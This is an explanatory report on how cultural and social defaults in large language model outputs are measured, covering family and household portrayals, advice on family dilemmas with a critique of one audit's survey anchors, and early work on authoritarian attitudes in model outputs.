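# Cultural and social defaults in large language model outputs: how they are measured and corrected

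## What a default is and how it differs from a stereotype

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People use them to draft letters, prepare lessons, get advice and write stories. Hardly any prompt describes everything that ends up in the text, so the model fills in the rest. Cultural and social defaults are the details it fills in about people, such as who makes up a family, who holds authority, how old somebody is and which country's customs apply.

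Take "write a story about saving money", an example from Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*. The request names a topic and nothing else. By the last line, though, the saver has an age. She lives alone, or with a husband, or with three generations under one roof. The prices are in some country's currency, and somebody gives the advice, perhaps a father, a bank clerk or a granddaughter with a phone. The user asked for none of this. (When Sojib and colleagues left age open in their own prompts, most of the protagonists were young adults.)

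### How a model fills the gap

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Saving money had never come easily to", for example, it might assign 4% to "Maya" and 0.1% to "Abdullah" (these figures are invented). Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce a different story each time.

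Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures the result as a tree. Each node is a text so far, each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities along its path:

P(story | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Social details often appear early in the generated text and influence what follows. Once the text contains "Maya, 29", a first flat is a much more likely subject than a widow's pension.

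A setting called temperature affects how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it samples tokens according to those probabilities. At 0, it always picks the most probable token, so a 60/40 lean can come out as 100%. Researchers use both settings, and percentages measured at different settings do not mean the same thing.

The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and adjust its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. This produces a "base model", which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through worked examples and partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. A company then builds a product around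 the model, usually with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message and is normally hidden from the user. Any of these steps can change a default, so a researcher who prompts the model directly may see a different default than a customer of the chat product does.

### The default as a distribution

A default, then, is a set of probabilities:

P(attribute = a | prompt silent on the attribute)

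In the savings story, the default for age is the full probability distribution over the protagonist's age, including how likely the protagonist is to be in their twenties, in their forties or over seventy. A bare prompt is one that leaves the attribute under study open, even if it specifies other details, so a prompt that names a country can still be bare about age. Each story is only one draw from the distribution, so estimating the default requires sending the prompt many times and counting how often each age appears.

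Counting has a wrinkle, which Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, build into their formal version. Some texts never reveal the attribute. They therefore keep two quantities apart, where the prompt fixes a place G, a role R and a format S:

ρ = Pr(the text reveals the attribute | G, R, S)

q(a) = Pr(attribute = a | G, R, S, and the text reveals it)

Suppose nine in ten stories don't mention religion, and every character in the rest is Christian. Then q is 100% Christian, but reporting it without ρ would hide the fact that most readers would see no mention of religion.

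Looking at the distribution of responses also helps avoid mistaking a common answer for the only one. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent "Write a metaphor about time" to 15 models, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by a long tail of rarer images. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors.) The river is therefore a strong default, but the same prompt sometimes produces other metaphors.

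Each default also belongs to one attribute, so a model's cultural lean can vary by topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compares metaphors written with no culture named to metaphors written for particular countries. It finds a lean toward the United States for "death" when the comparison is with China, India or Brazil, but none for "family". There is some support for treating a model's culture as a single setting. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 33.1% of responses to prompts that named no culture were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom.

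### What a default is easily mistaken for

A stereotype is a trait that the model attaches to a group named in the prompt. *StereoTales* (2026) tests for stereotypes by describing the main character in the prompt and checking what else the story adds about that person. A default appears when the prompt names no group. The two can overlap, and which term applies depends on which detail the prompt left open. In Rios-Sialer's experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, a request for a love story about a nurse mostly produced a woman in a relationship with a man. The prompt left gender open, so this is a default about gender, though it plainly rests on a stereotype about nurses. When the opening marked the nurse as male, same-sex relationships became more frequent. This is a stereotype in the strict sense, because the model attached an extra trait to a named group, male nurses.

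Missing knowledge can produce the same text as a default. If a chatbot gives a French user an oven temperature in Fahrenheit, it may not know which units France uses, or it may know and not apply that knowledge. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested for this difference using conversations that contained hints about the user's country, such as a local shop or a phone number. When asked, the models could name the country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they chose the right units much less often. The better models closed this gap when told to work out the user's background before answering, so they already had the knowledge. One Llama model still chose the wrong units after the user had stated a country, probably because it lacked the knowledge.

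A default also differs from the opinion a model gives when asked. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped birthday present, which by documented custom the host puts aside to open later. When the country was named, the models picked the documented behavior from two options 75.6% to 87.3% of the time. When they wrote advice freely, only 58.2% to 74.5% of it matched. Part of that difference comes from the format, because guessing between two options already scores 50%. Even so, a model that endorses a custom on a questionnaire may well leave it out of its advice.

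A model's default is also separate from its ability to adapt. When prompts named no country, advice from the models that Arif and colleagues tested fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries better than those of the rest, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Naming the country cut the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a map of countries' survey values. Five models clustered together when the prompt named no country and moved toward a country's position when the prompt named it. A developer could fairly call such models adaptable, but their default is unchanged, and users who don't mention where they live still get it.

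### The inherited part and the amplified part

Suppose couples with two children make up 60% of the households in a model's training text but 95% of the households in its stories. A model that matched its training text would produce 60%, so that share is inherited. The other 35 percentage points are amplification by the model. All other households together fall from 40% to 5%, an eighth of their share in the training text.

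The text need not match the world either. If such couples were only 35% of real households in the country concerned (also invented), the distance between the stories and the country would split in two:

95 − 35 = (60 − 35) + (95 − 60) = 25 + 35

Twenty-five points come from who gets written about, and 35 come from the model. Better training text would address the first source but might not change the 35 points that come from the model.

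Amplification that narrows the range of outputs is called homogenization. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a shift from the source data toward less varied outputs on a given task. By this definition, a model can have an overwhelming default without homogenization. If 95% of the families in the source data had been couples with two children, the same stories would reflect the data faithfully. Narrowing is not bad in itself, since making a model more accurate and less toxic also shrinks the set of likely answers, as Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon*.

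Outsiders can rarely inspect the training text, so Peter and colleagues compare the finished model with its base model instead. In the invented example, if couples with two children made up 70% of the base model's output, this method would attribute 25 of the 35 points to post-training. It would leave out the 10 points added during pretraining, which is why Peter and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative.

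A real case resembles the invented one. Miao and colleagues counted 113 million occurrences of "USD" in a large body of web text and 58 million for all the other currencies they tested combined, so "USD" made up about two-thirds of the total. When asked for a price with no hint of the user's country, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered in dollars 100% of the time. The model may have amplified a lean in its training data, but this comparison can't establish that, because the web text was not Gemini's own training data and the experiment ran at temperature 0, which can turn a two-thirds lean into 100% by itself. Outputs also don't always follow the more common form. Imperial units made up around 70% of the mentions of speed in the same text, but the models mostly used metric units to answer the measurement questions.

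Homogenization can also mean that different models give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case for this, finding that the 50 most similar responses to an open-ended request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues object that similarity means little without a baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the similarity threshold of 0.8 used in the original work. Pairs from the original data still passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than it first appeared.

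### Compared with what?

Whether 95% is too much depends on the reference distribution, which is the spread of values the outputs are compared with. The three main candidates are population shares, equal shares, and the user's circumstances. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026) argue in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* that no default is neutral. Choosing a reference distribution is one case where this difficulty arises.

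Zheng and colleagues asked six models, 30 times each, to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is higher than women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), and an equal split (50.0%). A model that wrote 33% women would match current chief executives but fall about 17 points short of the resident share, so "population shares" is ambiguous until someone specifies the population. Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident share when a story has no stated purpose. They argue that matching current job holders would make fidelity to today's labor market the goal, which needs its own defense.

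Equal shares depend on how the categories are divided. With four household types, extended families get 25%. If the list splits them into households with grandparents and households with cousins, there are five types at 20% each, and extended families get 40% even though the population is the same. In Zheng and colleagues' main test, where the prompts asked for a character's race, religion and sexual orientation without giving values, scoring the same stories against equal shares instead of population shares moved the typical score by 0.279 to 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1.

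A default can also be judged against a third reference, the user's own circumstances. A reader who lives with her grandparents gains little from a model whose stories match the census, since most of them will still show some other kind of household. This reference works well for units of measurement, because a country's units are standardized. It is riskier for families, because the model would have to stereotype users by guessing their household from a name or a turn of phrase.

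The usual reference for values, as opposed to circumstances, is the World Values Survey, which asks adults around the world about family, religion, politics and work. It has run since 1981 in over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the *World Values Survey* page of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. The 2017–2022 wave used mostly face-to-face interviews and nationally representative samples, normally equivalent to at least 1,200 people in countries of more than two million. The survey records what people say they value, which may differ from how they live.

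Researchers often sum up such answers on a scale from individualism, which puts personal choice first, to collectivism, which puts obligations to family and group first. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with two proverbs: the American "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" and the Japanese "the nail that sticks out gets hammered down." In the savings story, an individualist heroine might save for her own flat, and a collectivist one for her brother's school fees. A country's position on the scale is an average, and many Americans also pay for a brother's schooling.

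### One story and a million stories

As Zheng and colleagues put it, an invented character has no true identity for the text to get wrong, so no single savings story is wrong and only the pattern over many stories can be judged. At the invented rate of 95%, a million stories would include 50,000 households of any other kind, compared with 400,000 at the training text's rate of 60%. A user who asks for one story cannot see that 350,000 of these households are missing, and would have no reason to complain about the story she got.

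Human writers also have habits, but there are many writers and their habits differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI early that year. Peter and colleagues warn that when a few models serve so many readers, the power to decide which ideas circulate becomes concentrated in the few institutions that build them.

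## Family: households, couples and duties to relatives

A model can favor one kind of family in three ways. It can portray that family more often, so that most of the savers in its stories have a husband and two children. It can portray that family as better, with contented wives and lonely divorcees. And when a user asks whether her savings should go toward her own flat or her brother's school fees, it can advise her to put herself first or her relatives first. A model that favors a kind of family in one of these ways may not favor it in the others. For example, it could write mostly about married couples but portray their marriages as unhappy.

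### Who is in the couple

Rios-Sialer's nurse experiment gives detailed numbers on couples. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for a realistic one-paragraph love story centered on a nurse, with named characters, and varied how the answer began. In one version, the model wrote the whole story itself. In another, it continued from the opening "At the altar, the nurse and". Three further versions extended that opening with "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". The model wrote 201 stories for each version, 200 at a temperature of 1 and one at a temperature of 0.

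Three other models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) read every story and judged whether the nurse was male, whether the nurse was female, whether the couple was different-sex and whether it was same-sex. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The story's score on each point is the average of the three judges, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Averaging again over all the stories in a version gives what Rios-Sialer calls the system barycenter:

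barycenter = (mean male score, mean female score, mean different-sex score, mean same-sex score)

The scores are close to a list of percentages. A female score of 0.726 means that roughly 73% of the judgments were that the nurse was female.

| Opening supplied to the model | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
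| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| … "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| … "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| … "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

By default, the model wrote about a man and a woman almost every time, and no judge marked any couple as same-sex. The nurse was almost always a woman named Sarah. Only 72.6% of judgments marked the nurse as female, but that is because about a quarter assigned no gender. Among the rest, the female share was about 98%.

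Supplying "her partner" changed little, since the model was already writing female nurses. "Their partner" also changed little, which Rios-Sialer attributes to the model reading "their" as the couple's, not the nurse's. With "his partner", most nurses became men, and the same-sex score rose to 0.199, compared with 0.007 for "her partner". The word "partner" can't explain that difference, because both openings contain it.

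Rios-Sialer interprets the result as a hidden association between male nurses and gay relationships. That may be right, but a simpler explanation would produce some of the same numbers. The model usually writes the nurse as a woman with a male partner. If the pronoun makes the nurse a man and the partner sometimes stays male, the result is a couple of two men. Running the test on a job that the model usually gives to men could help tell the explanations apart. If "the firefighter and her partner" produced a similar rise in couples of two women, the cause would be a leftover default about the partner's gender and would have little to do with nurses.

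The default of a female nurse also persisted in some stories after "his partner", where about 12% of the judgments still identified the nurse as a woman. One of these stories has the nurse and his partner saying their vows, then follows Marcus, who reheats Sarah's dinner and watches her sleep between her double shifts. The model kept the male pronoun for Marcus but made Sarah the nurse.

These findings come from one model, one occupation and one kind of story. A model writing a love story may follow the conventions of romance fiction, which may differ from its defaults when a user mentions a spouse in passing. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to such passing mentions. They paid 100 native English speakers in Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 short texts. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded,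 to rewrite each text, once as journalism and once as comedy.

Some of the rewrites changed or filled in people's genders to produce a man and a woman. In one input, Eli Thompson was cooking dinner for "the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband", although Eli is usually a man's name. Another writer said Emma had broken up with them, and Gemini called Emma "his partner". A third was about to marry Kelsey and looked forward to calling her "my wife", which Gemini turned into a joke about making "an honest man" of the writer. Neither of these last two writers had stated their own gender, and Gemini filled it in from their partner's.

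It is hard to say how common this is, because Kotek and colleagues do not count partner errors separately. They group them with other unplanned mistakes, such as assuming that someone who hunts is a man, and together these make up 2.2% of the data. When the input called the main character "he" or "she", the models got that person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time. They added a gender far more often when the input used "they" or no pronoun, as one would expect of a default.

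The same assumption appears when a model only has to read. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) gave film dialogues to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both released in 2023, and asked what relationship the speakers had. They swapped the speakers' names and kept the rest of the words fixed. The models recognized fewer of the romances when both names belonged to the same gender, and fewest when both were men's. When the models did answer "romantic", they were right about equally often whichever genders the names suggested (78% to 84% of the time for the smaller Llama model), so they missed more same-gender romances because they gave that answer less often. All the dialogues came from scenes between a man and a woman, so the study doesn't show how the models would do with lines written for a same-sex couple.

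### Fathers, traditions and the rest of the household

Evidence about relatives outside the couple is weaker. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete two story openings. In one, the character gets out of bed, and in the other, the character collects a matric certificate (the South African school-leaving qualification) and can't wait to tell the family. They repeated each opening with twelve names that suggest different racial and gender groups in South Africa, producing 96 stories in total.

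Parents behaved much the same way whatever the character's name. Fathers were stoic, smelled of engine oil and nodded quietly, while mothers cried, hugged people and stated the story's message. In the stories about Black male characters, though, the father was "frequently absent", having died or disappeared before the story began. This report classes the silent father as a default but the missing father as a stereotype, because he appears only with certain names.

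McKenna and Tshuma give no figure for "frequently". Two of the twelve names clearly belong to Black men, and a third, Thando Magadla, has a first name that is more often male than female. Two openings and four chatbots produced eight stories per name, so the finding rests on 16 to 24 stories. They also make no comparison with actual South African households, so the stories could overstate, match or understate the absence of fathers. Their objection doesn't depend entirely on that comparison. They argue that the missing Black father has a long history in official reports that blamed poverty on family breakdown, and that a story can revive that idea whatever the true rate is. They present the study as small and exploratory, and it is more useful as a reason to measure how often fathers are absent from such stories than as an estimate of the rate.

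Models also emphasize tradition more for some cultures than for others. *Biased Tales* (Rooein and colleagues, 2025), a collection of AI-written children's stories, contained more traditional than modern themes when the child was not Western, according to a summary in *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A Nigerian or Iranian child in these stories, for example, is more likely to be learning an inherited custom than doing something common among children everywhere today.

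Part of this may come from naming the nationality. A model could reasonably treat "Iranian child" as a request for a visibly Iranian story, and tradition is an easy way to make it one. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) offers some support. The study used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries, from a prompt that named only the nationality and the length. Across countries, including Western ones, the stories mostly shared one plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events. So an emphasis on tradition in stories about Iranian children isn't enough to show a lean. Showing one requires comparing these stories with ones about, say, Canadian children under the same prompt, as *Biased Tales* does.

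Ouyang and colleagues extended the idea to 349,920 stories in eight languages, written by three small open-weight models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B). Another model listed the adjectives, settings and cultural references in each story. The two larger models described girls in more communal terms than boys in every language. In Qwen's output, forests and rivers appeared more often in stories about boys, and kitchens and gardens in stories about girls.

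Rios-Sialer scored the sexes of the couple, Kotek and colleagues tracked gendered words, and Ouyang and colleagues recorded traits and settings. None of these studies reports how many invented households contain a couple with children, three generations, a single parent or no children. Their results therefore can't show whether models write too few extended families, or by how much.

Such a count would need only a bare prompt that doesn't mention family, a rule for deciding who lives in the home, and a record of how many stories never reveal it. (Ouyang and colleagues' prompts specify the parent's role, so a count of their stories would measure something slightly different.) The World Values Survey provides a partial reference distribution. As well as people's values, it records how many others live with them, whether they live with their own parents or their in-laws, whether they are married,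 divorced, widowed or single, and how many children they have.

### Which families the text treats as good

A model could write about every household type in the right proportion and still portray married people as happy and everyone else as sad. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, looked for such differences in ten South Asian languages. They described a person by religion (Hindu or Muslim), gender, marital status (married, divorced, widowed or single) and number of children (none, one or many), which gives 48 combinations. For each combination, the open model mT0-xxl wrote stories, to-do lists and descriptions of the person's hobbies and values, 100,800 texts in total. The researchers translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 words that the literature on South Asian societies links to expectations about such people.

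The score for a word t combines how common it is in the texts about one kind of person with how rare it is elsewhere:

score(t) = (uses of t ÷ all words in those texts) × [log((N + 1) ÷ (d + 1)) + 1]

N is the number of combinations of person and task, and d is the number of those combinations in which the word occurs. The "bias score" for that kind of person and that task is the sum of the scores of all the listed words.

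Married people scored highest. In the to-do lists written in Indo-Aryan languages (such as Hindi, Urdu and Bengali), they scored 0.206, against 0.173 for single people. The word list contains both praise and insults, and the formula counts them alike. A high score therefore means that the text uses many loaded words, and isn't by itself evidence of prejudice against married people.

In the stories, the words "love" and "happy" stood out for married Hindu men, "lonely" for single men, "fight" for divorced men, "isolate" for single Muslim mothers, and "lose" for divorced and widowed women. Rinki and colleagues conclude that the model favored marriage and stigmatized people outside it. The contrast between "happy" and "lonely" supports this conclusion. "Lose" is weaker evidence, at least for widows, because even a sympathetic story about a widow would probably mention that she lost her husband.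 Word counts can't distinguish a text that expresses pity for unmarried people from one that describes a difficult time in someone's life.

The number of children made no consistent difference to the scores. In the Indo-Aryan to-do lists, people without children scored 0.181 and people with many scored 0.179, while in the Dravidian languages of southern India, people with many children scored slightly higher. These results don't rule out bias in the model. One Telugu text suggested that a childless divorced man could be expected to have few interests. The word list missed this because the literature behind it discussed the stigma of childlessness only for women.

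Gender mattered far more than either. Women scored 0.307 in the Indo-Aryan to-do lists and men 0.043, with "housewife", "clean" and "chore" among the women's typical words. These figures describe a model from 2022, which the researchers chose partly because the open alternatives they tried wrote gibberish or ran too slowly. The figures are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would describe a widow in Hindi. They also measure stereotypes rather than defaults, since every prompt stated the person's marital status.

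### Advice when relatives disagree

Advice is where a lean could do the most direct harm or good, because a user may act on it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, ran an audit of ten personal dilemmas on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in early 2026. The askers want to know whether to:

- leave a degree that their parents chose and paid for
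- keep a job after marriage, against the husband's wishes
- challenge a manager's bad decision
- accept an arranged match without feeling any connection
- end an unhappy marriage when there are young children
- take a job abroad as the eldest child of aging parents
- see a therapist although the family calls it shameful
- miss a religious festival for a professional event
- question a doctor's treatment
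- report a relative who is harming other people

The countries were Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the country, such as "I am from India". For the United States, the prompts were only in English without that sentence. The other nine countries had the other three combinations, which gives 10 dilemmas × 3 models × (1 + 9 × 3) = 840 answers. The models ran at a temperature of 0 with no system prompt.

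Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averaged the two ratings. It then compared the result with an "anchor", meant to show where the country's people stand on the same issue. The anchor takes the average answer to a World Values Survey question and stretches it onto the same scale:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

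gap = advice score − anchor

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. By country, it was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. By topic, it was largest for a wife's career (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8), while the advice on challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than its anchor (−0.26). Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the anchors (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata took this to mean that the models had learned an outdated picture of the Japanese as group-minded, when the survey shows them to be fairly individualist.

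### The survey questions behind the gap

Everything in the last paragraph except the order of the three models depends on the anchors, which have a serious problem. The audit gives the number of each survey question it used, but in the official 2017–2022 World Values Survey questionnaire, most of those numbers belong to questions about something else.

| Dilemmas | What the audit says the question measures | Number cited | What the questionnaire asks there |
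|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, manager, doctor | Deference to authority | Q71 | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Gender roles | Q75 | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged match, unhappy marriage | Attitudes to divorce | Q45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Job abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives |
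| Therapist, religious festival | Religion | Q6 | How important religion is in one's life |

The dilemma and its anchor are about the same subject only in the last row. Eight of the audit's ten dilemmas have an anchor about a different subject. For example, the audit compares advice on a wife's career with how much people trust universities.

The published numbers suggest that the audit used the wrong questions in its calculation, and didn't just misreport them in the write-up. In the survey's US data, which the IHSN Survey Catalog lists online, 1,438 people said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, 828 didn't mind and 314 called it a bad thing. Without survey weights, the audit's formula turns these answers into a score of 2.13, close to its US anchor of 2.10 for "divorce". One near match could be luck, but the "authority" anchors also look like answers about trust in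 government. They put China at the collectivist extreme of 1.00 and Mexico at the individualist extreme of 5.00, above the United States at 4.10. That would be a strange ranking of deference at home and at work, but it is quite believable as a ranking of distrust in government.

Those extremes are reason for caution. Under the formula, a country reaches exactly 5.00 only if every respondent picks the same end of the scale. The audit says this happened and isn't an anomaly, but national surveys of a thousand or more people don't produce unanimity on questions like these, so something else must have gone into the scaling. A smaller problem is that India's anchor for a wife's career is 2.08 in the audit's worked example but 1.00 in its full list.

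To check its choice of questions, the audit had GPT-4o independently assign the ten dilemmas to the five topics, and its assignments matched the audit's for seven of the ten. This tests whether a dilemma about an arranged match belongs under "divorce", but it can't reveal that the question filed under "divorce" is about something else.

This problem affects Japan's reversal most. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5.00, the top of the scale, so no answer to those dilemmas could have produced a positive gap. The advice for Japan scored 3.68 on average, almost the same as the advice for Mexico (3.69) and China (3.65), and on the individualist side of the midpoint. Japan stands out because its anchors average 4.11. The reversal grew slightly stronger when Jeripity Venkata tested it by dropping the marriage and gender dilemmas, but the remaining anchors have the same fault. The models may well hold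 an outdated view of Japan, but this audit can't show that they do.

The strength of the statistical result doesn't make up for measuring the gap from the wrong point. The audit reports a t value of 15.65 for the average gap, which would all but rule out chance, but it treats 840 answers to ten dilemmas as independent of each other. Allowing for the dependence between answers lowers the corresponding t value for Claude to between 3.9 and 6.8, which is still large.

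A repaired version could use items from the same questionnaire on whether divorce is justifiable (Q185), whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (Q38), whether children suffer when a mother works for pay (Q28), and whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life (Q27).

### What the answers show without the survey

The advice scores don't depend on the survey and are useful without it. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the audit's closest condition to a bare prompt, answers averaged 4.23 out of 5. Adding the sentence that named one of the nine other countries lowered the average to 3.71. The average was 3.05 for India, which is almost exactly balanced, and 4.40 for Germany, slightly above the score with no country named. The default was therefore clearly individualist, but naming a country in one sentence could change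 the answers substantially. Prompt language had a smaller effect, in opposite directions for Claude and Gemini.

Comparisons between the models are also valid, because all three were tested on the same dilemmas with the same anchors, which cancel out. Gemini's advice was about 0.4 points less individualist than that of the other two.

The ranking of topics also roughly holds. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives advice scores of about 4.3 for a wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged match, 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, 3.2 for the religious festival and 3.1 for the manager. The models favored personal choice much more strongly in marriage than at work, but their advice still took relatives into account to some extent. DeepSeek-V3, which also rated separate aspects of each answer, gave about 4.6 for personal autonomy and 2.77 for attention to family, only a little under the midpoint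 of 3.

The two judges' scores correlate at 0.575, so they share about a third of their variation (0.575² ≈ 0.33). That is poor agreement for deciding whether a particular answer was individualist, but it matters less for averages over hundreds of answers, where random disagreements tend to cancel. A bias that both judges share would not cancel, and nobody checked their ratings against those of people from the countries concerned. The absolute score of 4.23 is therefore less certain than the difference between 4.23 and 3.05.

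Another worry is that the judges were told the user's country, so they might have rated the same advice as more collectivist when it was for an Indian. The audit happens to include a small test of this. Nigeria's local language in the study was English, so its prompts with no country named were identical to the American ones. The answers scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told she was American, so the label made little difference for that pair at least.

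The dilemmas themselves pose a harder problem, because in none of the ten does the asker want to do what the family wants. The wife does not want to give up her career. The student hates the degree and has a passion for something else. The person with anxiety says they need help, and a doctor has recommended a therapist. A model that simply sided with the asker would score as individualist on nearly all ten. A model that followed ordinary medical advice about severe anxiety would also score as individualist on that dilemma.

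This also complicates the use of any national average, even an average of answers to the right question. If most people in a country think that a wife should stay at home, the average is closer to the view of the husband in the dilemma than to that of the woman asking. Advice that matched it would be to give in. She has to live among those people, so arguably the advice she gets should take their views seriously. That is a reason to explain the likely consequences to her, but less obviously a reason to change the recommendation.

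Separating a lean toward individualism from a habit of agreeing with the user would require dilemmas in which the user prefers family duty. For example, a woman might want to leave her job and care for her husband's parents, while her friends insist that she would be throwing her life away. A model that favors personal choice, whatever the choice, should support her. If it urged her to keep the job, it would be favoring one kind of life over another, which is a different lean from the one the audit was designed to measure.

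## Governance: regimes, authority and leadership

Suppose a user asks for a story about a village whose well has run dry. The user doesn't say who decides what to do, so the model may supply a chief, an elected council, a government engineer or a meeting of everyone in the square. The villagers may obey or argue, and whoever is in charge may give orders or ask for ideas. One story can therefore contain several defaults about power, some hierarchical and others egalitarian.

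### Four kinds of political lean

Regime preference is a view about how rulers should gain power and what should limit them. The World Values Survey measures it with questions about how good it would be to have a democratic system, a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, army rule, rule by experts, or religious law. Deference to authority concerns how far people should obey whoever is in charge. Someone who votes in every election can still think that children, patients and soldiers should do as they are told. Leadership style is how a person runs a group, so a company in a democracy can have an autocratic boss. Left–right leaning concerns policies such as taxes and welfare, and dictatorships can be left-wing or right-wing.

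Left–right leaning has attracted far more research than deference to authority or views on types of regime. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the 38 statements of a German voting-advice quiz. All of the models leaned left, the smallest by 9% on average and the largest by 22%, on a scale where 100% would give every seat in parliament to the leftmost party. These scores don't measure whether the models support parliamentary government itself.

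Some studies don't separate economic views from attitudes to authority. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models classified sentences about left-libertarian politicians as more positive than sentences about right-authoritarian ones. Those politicians differ on both, so the contrast alone can't show which difference affects the classifications.

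### Authoritarian answers and authoritarian writing

The most detailed evidence on deference comes from Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes. It uses a concept from the psychologist Bob Altemeyer, right-wing authoritarianism, which despite its name does not refer to party politics. The concept has three components:

- aggression: support for harming people when a proper authority approves of it
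- submission: general acceptance of what authorities say, and willingness to comply
- conventionalism: strong commitment to a society's traditional norms

In the village story, submission might mean that everyone digs where the chief points without asking why. The story shows aggression if the chief has a doubter beaten and the beating is presented as right, and conventionalism if the new well must go where the ancestors would have put it.

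Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, always in English. They began with 15 questionnaires that social scientists had validated on people, 354 statements in all. One statement calls for law and order in place of more civil rights. The models first chose from fixed answers, then responded to the same statements in their own words.

The next test used 120 scenarios, each with five possible actions ranging from least to most authoritarian. The last test used 1,000 realistic, neutrally worded writing requests on political issues, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. An LLM judge marked a text as authoritarian if it expressed any of the three components without enough criticism.

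For the free answers to the questionnaires, three judge models from different regions had to agree before an answer counted as authoritarian. This strict rule made them miss a lot. They caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers in a hand-checked sample and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Einwiller and colleagues therefore corrected the raw rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

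If the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the estimate would be (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ (0.38 − 0.03) = 20%. The corrected figures are rough because the catch rate comes from a small sample. GigaChat, a Russian model, scored 79.0%, with a plausible range from 51.6% to 100%.

On this test, the share of authoritarian answers ranged from 15.1% for YandexGPT 5 Lite to 79.0% for GigaChat. On the realistic writing requests, it ranged from roughly 1% to 7.7%, with Grok 4.1 Fast the highest. Someone who requested one such text every working day would get about 20 authoritarian ones a year from Grok, and two or three from a model at 1%.

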